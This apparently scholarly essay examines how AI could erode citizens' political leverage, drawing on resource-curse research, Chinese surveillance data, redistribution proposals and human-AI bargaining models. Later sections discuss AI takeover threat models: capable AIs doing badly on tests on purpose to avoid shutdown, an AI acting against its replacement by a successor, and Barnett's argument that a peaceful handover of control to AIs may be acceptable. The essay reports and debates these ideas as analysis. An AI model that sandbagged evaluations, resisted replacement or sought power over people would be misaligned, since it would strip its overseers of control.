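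The firmest finding in political scientist Michael Ross's review of the research, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013), is that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Ross examined 114 countries that were authoritarian in 1960, or at independence if that came later. None of those with high oil and gas income per person had successfully transitioned to democracy by 2006. He also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

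The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can cut taxes, pay for services and buy off rivals, so citizens demand less of them. An experiment in an Indonesian district supports part of this explanation. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not.

The evidence is weakest for countries that are already democracies, the case that matters most for AI. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help bring down poorer ones. There are too few oil-rich democracies to be sure.

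The effect on authoritarian states also seems to have begun only in the late 1970s, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. This suggests that AI would free governments from depending on their citizens only if governments collected much of the profit. If AI companies kept it, governments might depend on those companies instead.

As a country's resource wealth grows, the risk of civil conflict first rises and then falls. Oil wealth per head is dangerous at the level of Nigeria or Iran but not at the level of Saudi Arabia, probably because very rich governments can pay for both security and favours. Ross warns that the link between oil and conflict is reliable only if researchers also consider where in a country the oil lies. If AI followed the same pattern, the most dangerous period would come when the state was rich enough to be worth seizing but could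 not yet afford to satisfy everyone.

Critics doubt that oil causes authoritarianism. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) followed each country over time instead of comparing oil states with other states, because the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to oil. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy. Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change*, and Ross reports that the result no longer holds once the model allows oil's effect to change after 1980.

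Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that oil has political effects but think it harms democracy mainly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They consider the small Gulf states a biased sample of survivors, and find no general effect after correcting for this. Indonesia and Mexico both became democracies while they were major oil producers. Oil money did not save the Shah of Iran in 1979, and Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument that he had no independent social class behind him.

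Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, offers a model that could explain why oil states differ. In the model, leaders who face few limits before oil money arrives have little reason to accept limits afterwards. The United States and Canada were already democracies when they became large oil producers. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that the rules in force before a government comes to rely on AI revenue would matter more than any it adopted later.

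We can use oil states to study what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. But these states still need human police, officials and soldiers, so we can't use them to test what would happen if a government stopped needing its citizens for anything.

### Surveillance and protest in China

Some early evidence on AI and policing comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched reports of local unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

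In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local police bought more facial recognition AI and sharper cameras. Forces that bought more of the AI later hired fewer officers and shifted towards desk jobs. This is a small, measured example of a government needing fewer people to keep order.

It is harder to tell whether the systems reduced unrest, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely unrest is but which nobody controls. When the weather made unrest more likely, less of it occurred in places where the police had already acquired more facial recognition. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference. Unrest also helped the industry, as companies had produced about 49 per cent more software two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest.

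The study covers one technology in one country, and Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. Workers led more than half of those in the last quarter, and protests over unpaid wages reached a new peak. Surveillance has not stopped people with urgent economic complaints from protesting, but there might have been even more unrest without the cameras, so these figures do not contradict the study.

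The count then fell to 846 between April and June 2026, 45 per cent lower than a year earlier. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February. The group finds many protests through Chinese social media, and estimates that posts about protest on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much protest there was.

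Governments could also use AI to divide people. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which AI makes persuasion easier, and a single ruling elite then benefits from splitting public opinion, even under majority rule. The model leaves out the harms of a divided society, including political violence, so it can't show whether citizens would become passive or fight one another.

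### Would voters stop it in time?

Citizens of democracies who noticed their influence shrinking could elect governments that limited AI, which would be easier than revolting. Opponents of data centres have already changed some local policies.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that each safeguard depends on others that AI is also weakening. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Legislators may come to rely on AI even to explain what existing laws mean. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains leverage over them. By the time a majority wants to stop, the government might depend on AI for its revenue, services and defence, and voters could elect a new government that would still depend on it.

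This reply is convincing about a late attempt to stop but much less so about an early one. Early limits on AI might prove as durable as the railway gauge Parliament chose for Britain in 1846. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would check it, such as backlash. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, so people need not lose influence everywhere at once. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries which keep people in charge may fall behind their rivals.

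The disagreement is about whether voters would act before their governments come to depend on AI. If wages rose first and collapsed later, voters who waited for proof would act too late. But people sometimes act without waiting for proof, as the American slaveholders and the Italian protesters of 1994 did.

### Two opposed blocs

Voters may also disagree about what they want. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI entrepreneurs, the industry's employees, the firms that build its infrastructure, and everyone else whose living depends on it. Their opponents would be "anti-AI radicals", people who have lost a job or their independence to AI. People's relationships with AI could widen the split, since some would grow attached to AI companions while others would resent AI that watched or directed them. He thinks redistribution or protected jobs could prevent such a conflict.

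The prediction has some support from history. Nottinghamshire miners kept working in 1984 because they thought their own pits were safe, and strikers attacked men who worked. A conflict over AI might likewise be fought between people, with the AI systems taking no side. But the British miners knew which pits were under threat. Many people use AI at work and fear that it will replace them, so they could join either bloc or neither. Jedlička describes how the blocs might form but does not estimate how likely they are.

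### Three scenarios

These conditions could combine in at least three ways. All three are speculation, and nobody has a sound basis for giving them probabilities.

In an early political backlash, people act on the losses they expect. Professionals lead unions and parties while employers still need their work, and governments limit AI to win votes. Jedlička calls the strongest version of this a "social singularity", in which the expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. American farmers in 1933 and Scottish crofters in the 1880s won concessions similarly, mostly through votes but with some violence.

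If violent conflict came late, it would follow years of apparent calm. Incomes would hold up until wages collapsed or the state cut its payments, and then people who had expected to share in the gains would turn against the whole system, like the drivers in Hirschman's tunnel. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a revolt that seemed sudden. By then the rebels would have little leverage, and he notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

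If people lose power quietly, no single step is worth fighting over. They stay comfortable, each gains something from AI, and their institutions come to depend on it. The weaker state in Fearon's model gives way in a similar manner, one small concession at a time. The process might stop at relative loss or continue until people could no longer defend their standard of living.

| Sign | Early political backlash | Late violent conflict | Quiet loss |
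|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and jobs | Fear spreads while most people still earn wages | Wages or state payments fall suddenly after years of growth | Incomes hold up while wages shrink as a share of the economy |
| Elections | Parties win by promising limits on AI and impose them | Parties win on the same promise but fail to keep it | AI policy hardly changes, whoever wins |
| Displaced professionals | They lead unions and lawful campaigns | Some lead illegal or armed groups | Most find a comfortable niche |
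| Police and army | Mostly human | Partly automated, with some units refusing orders | Mostly automated |
| Protest | Frequent and mostly lawful | Rare or hidden, then sudden | Rare even where people can report it freely |

Protest counts alone would not distinguish a quiet loss of leverage from the years before a violent conflict. Jedlička points out that revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them, and censorship can make a discontented country look calm. Measures of leverage would give earlier warning, including the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, the number of people a government needs in its police and army, and, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, the share of major company decisions that AI makes. If people's leverage fell for several years while AI policy stayed the same, the chance of an early backlash would be passing, whether or not anyone was protesting.

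## What could make a settlement hold, and would a peaceful one be enough?

People who bargained over AI while they still had leverage would need terms that held after they lost it. Otherwise the other side could break the deal once it grew stronger, just as the landowners' rivals could stop paying in the bargaining example. The party that broke the deal might be a future government, the owners of AI companies or, in some forecasts, AI systems themselves.

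### Sharing the gains

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the heads of two leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed taxing capital instead of labour and giving citizens a share of ownership. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suspected that a large basic income would be only a small part of a solution.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) ask which proposals would still reduce inequality if AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume humans keep control of it. In their model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the scarce hardware it needs, such as chips and robots. Only policies that share out the income from that hardware have a lasting effect.

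A universal basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone without conditions, is the easiest to revoke. A government could let it shrink relative to incomes without abolishing it. If the payment starts at a fifth of average income and stays the same while average income grows by 10 per cent a year, after 25 years it will be worth less than 2 per cent of average income. Growiec and colleagues would therefore tie the payment to income from capital, but they expect capital owners to lobby against this. Owners could also move their capital abroad unless countries acted together. No country has yet adopted a permanent basic income.

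Fast growth could make even wasteful redistribution valuable. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a tax on AI owners' consumption after a sudden jump in productivity. If those owners consumed twenty times as much as everyone consumes today, for example, a 10 per cent tax could fund transfers equal to today's total consumption even if half the revenue were wasted. Recipients would avoid an absolute loss but would still be much worse off relative to the owners. The tax would also require a government still able and willing to impose it.

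Universal basic capital gives people a claim on capital instead of cash, so its value grows with the economy and doesn't need to be indexed. How easily people could lose it depends on whether a public fund or individuals hold it. A government can cut a public fund's payments in any budget. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payments, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Individual shares are harder to take away but easy to sell. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people sold them cheaply to dealers. Growiec and colleagues would stop people from transferring or accumulating their holdings. This would prevent what happened in Russia, but a share that nobody can sell is worth only the income it pays, which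 a later government could cut.

Either version would also have to include new companies. The most valuable AI company of 2040 may not exist yet, in which case nobody can buy its shares today. Beren Millidge thinks a similar difficulty helped ruin the aristocrats.

*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper about robots, called proposals for basic income and guaranteed access to computing "very sparse and abstract". Some proposals have since become more specific. Growiec and colleagues describe one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they would have to pay before building anything. But a later government could issue more permits or keep the money.

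### A tax on AI use

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies charge by the token. *Position* proposes taxing these charges. At a 10 per cent rate, for example, the government would collect 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, even if the model ran abroad. Data-centre operators would check the companies' token counts.

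The paper's fiscal argument uses a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of national income, is (1 − *k*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *k*)), where *k* is capital's share of income and *e* measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. With *e* at 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent when workers receive 60 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when they receive 10 per cent. *Position* argues that governments should pass the new tax before labour's share falls, while they still depend on their citizens' labour.

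The argument for acting early is sound, but the proposal only partly follows it. To avoid discouraging innovation, *Position* suggests phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels". The law might pass early, but AI companies would owe the first large payments when they were most powerful. The tax would also replace revenue from workers with revenue from AI, so the government would still stop depending on workers. Kulveit and colleagues make the same objection to redistribution in general.

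The tax also faces practical obstacles. A company could avoid it by running an open model on its own computers. Outside auditors can't yet verify token counts reliably without access to a model's internal workings, which companies want to keep secret. A stronger country might also force a weaker one to repeal the tax, as the United States tried to do when it threatened tariffs over European digital services taxes. *Position* suggests that a coalition would be harder to intimidate, and notes that the European Union passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

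Growiec and colleagues find that the token tax could reduce inequality at first but would become irrelevant as software's share of income dwindled. This conflicts less than it seems to with *Position*, which deals only with the period in which people are still the main consumers. The tax might be useful during the transition, but it would be a poor permanent guarantee because it could lose its effect without anyone repealing it.

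### What made earlier promises last

Courts protected losing groups when governments were willing to enforce their rulings. The Cherokee won their case in 1832 but still lost their land because the government would not enforce the judgment. The tribes of Washington State got their salmon after winning in 1974 because the government did enforce that judgment, which the tribes of the 1850s could not have guaranteed.

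Bonds can protect a losing group if other people would suffer from a default. Japan's government redeemed the samurai's bonds, although by 1877 it had defeated the only samurai army that could threaten it. Many former samurai had invested their bonds in new national banks, so a default would have damaged the banking system the government was trying to build. But having many bondholders is not enough. In 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government repudiated the tsar's debts, including bonds held by more than a million French savers, whose goodwill it did not expect to need.

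Votes can preserve a payment long after the group that won it has shrunk. American farmers kept their support payments partly because the Senate gives a thinly populated farm state as many seats as California. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly relies on votes to protect humans even if AIs come to control much of the economy. It expects humans to keep the power to elect governments, regulate AI and redistribute its gains. That power would protect people only if elected governments could still enforce their decisions on whoever controlled the AI.

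The west-coast dockers' best protection was that they could close the ports whenever a contract expired, so they did not have to rely on a promise made in 1960. People displaced by AI would have less to withhold. The nearest substitute might be to ensure that others would also lose money if the promise were broken. If banks, insurers and soldiers' pension funds held the same AI shares as ordinary citizens, a government could not easily cancel the citizens' shares alone. Like the samurai's bonds, this would work only while the government still needed banks and soldiers.

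### If AI systems were the rising party

So far, the parties who might break the promise have been human. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2026) applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems whose abilities are broadly human and whose goals conflict with ours. Goldstein gives three reasons the two sides might fail to reach a deal.

Each side might misjudge its chances, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. AI's power would also keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, so neither side could expect today's terms to last. Once fighting had begun, the two sides might also struggle to agree on limits. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have nothing equivalent to protect. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AI systems territory or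 a part in democratic politics.

Barnett replies that an AI would usually do better to compromise than to fight. War destroys resources and might end in defeat, whereas an AI could get rich by trading within the law. He argues that humans who were easy to beat would be too weak to be worth fighting. He expects many competing AIs instead of a single hostile bloc, and thinks they would inherit human legal institutions, under which people could keep their property. He doesn't rule out violence, and has put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent.

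Both arguments depend on who the parties are. One reader objected that Goldstein imagines a unified humanity facing a unified AI side, and Goldstein acknowledged that the paper discusses this problem without resolving it. Another reader thought that a dangerous AI might be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane. If so, both Goldstein's remedies and Barnett's compromise would fail.

Shared law also has a mixed record of protecting the weaker side. British landowners lost their dominance under laws that let them sell their land at market prices. Barnett thinks colonial conquest is a poor comparison for AI because colonisers and the people they conquered had separate legal systems. But the Cherokee won a case in the colonisers' own court, and the ruling did not protect them.

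*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that people could still lose badly even if Barnett is right about peace. In its model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *h* be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI, *d* the fraction of its output that AI would lose without people's cooperation, and *c* the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. An AI that cares nothing for people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than they were before AI only if *h* < *d* + *c*.

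Suppose people need a tenth of the resources. If AI depends on people for 30 per cent of its output, a bargain could meet that need. If its dependence falls to 5 per cent and people could destroy another 2 per cent, the AI will give up at most 7 per cent, which is less than they need. People might still prefer this to a war they would lose, so there would be peace, but they would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

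Barnett's best answer is that growth could make people very cheap to support. Mohseni agrees that better technology would lower *h* and that an AI able to get what it wanted elsewhere might leave people alone. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to support people even if it cost very little, and one whose goals always benefited from more resources could outbid them for land and energy without breaking any law. Holding such an AI to the law would require an enforcer strong enough to control it, probably another AI that people would then have to trust.

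The model depends on assumptions that Mohseni states, including that AI will need people less as it improves and that people's power to harm it will shrink relative to what it can produce. If new kinds of human work kept appearing, the bargain could last. Even then, a few people might receive most of the benefit, because whoever controlled the supply of chips would have leverage over AI, while interchangeable workers would have almost none.

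Mohseni also finds a problem with Goldstein's first remedy. If people stop any AI that tests show to be highly capable, every capable AI has a reason to do badly on the tests, even a well-meaning one that wants to keep working. The tests could then fail when people most needed them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AIs might prove their commitments to each other with tools that reveal their internal workings. If people could trust such tools, an AI might be able to make a more believable promise than any landowner or manufacturer could.

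Bargaining theory implies that humans, as the declining side, would have the stronger reason to act first, most likely by shutting AI down. Mohseni finds that they may do so even when both sides would gain from continuing, unless the AI can make a binding commitment in advance. The time to demand that commitment is while people can still halt AI development. An AI might also be in decline if it expected a more obedient successor to replace it. Barnett accepts that this is a better reason to fear a sudden takeover than those he usually argues against.

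### Is a peaceful loss of control acceptable?

In his comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Barnett argues that losing power peacefully need not be bad. People accept that their children will inherit the world, and he thinks that sophisticated AIs with their own goals may deserve a future just as much. He considers loyalty to one species a weak reason to deny them one. Some aristocrats came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance, and he expects humans to change similarly. Some might upload their minds to computers and join the AIs. He concedes that this view is extremely unpopular.

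One reader called it "advance capitulation to whoever takes over" and asked whether Barnett would hand over all his belongings on the same basis. The reader argued that anyone can make a defeat desirable by deciding to value the winner, but that people could just as well decide to be happy with anything. Changing one's values to suit the winner therefore does not show whether the winner ought to have won.

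The objection is decisive if AIs deserve concern only because they will be powerful. Barnett's case is stronger if they deserve it for some other reason, such as being able to suffer. That reason would apply equally to AIs that never gained power, so people would also have to treat today's weak systems well if they could suffer. But nobody knows whether AIs feel anything. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared. If AIs have no experiences, a peaceful handover would leave the future without anyone to experience it.

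Even if AIs deserve concern, it doesn't follow that humans should lose control. British aristocrats kept their votes when commoners gained theirs, so the comparison supports sharing power with AIs more than giving it up. Barnett speaks of sharing, but he also expects people's share of wealth and influence to keep shrinking. The reader doubted whether the AIs would then extend the same concern to humans.

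Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, even if nobody uses force and living standards never fall. People would no longer be able to direct the world's resources towards ends they chose. The best argument for this view is that people couldn't take control back, even if they discovered that the AIs feel nothing or have terrible goals. If people kept control, a later generation could still give it to AIs if it became convinced that they deserve it. Kulveit and colleagues also think the loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction.

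Critics can reply that human control has often been disastrous. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human institutions have seized property and committed genocide, and they don't claim that present ones are just. They judge institutions by whether people get what they want, a standard that leaves out any interests AIs may have. Most people also already have very little influence over the future. An English farm labourer in 1830 had no vote, and his main protection was that farmers needed his work. AI would remove that kind of protection, so his example gives people with little formal power more reason to fear the change.

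Barnett also replies that humans will probably lose power whatever they do, even under strict regulation. If he is right, humans can only delay the loss and influence its terms. That would weaken the case for trying to keep control forever, but it would not make the loss a good thing. It would also make the terms matter more.
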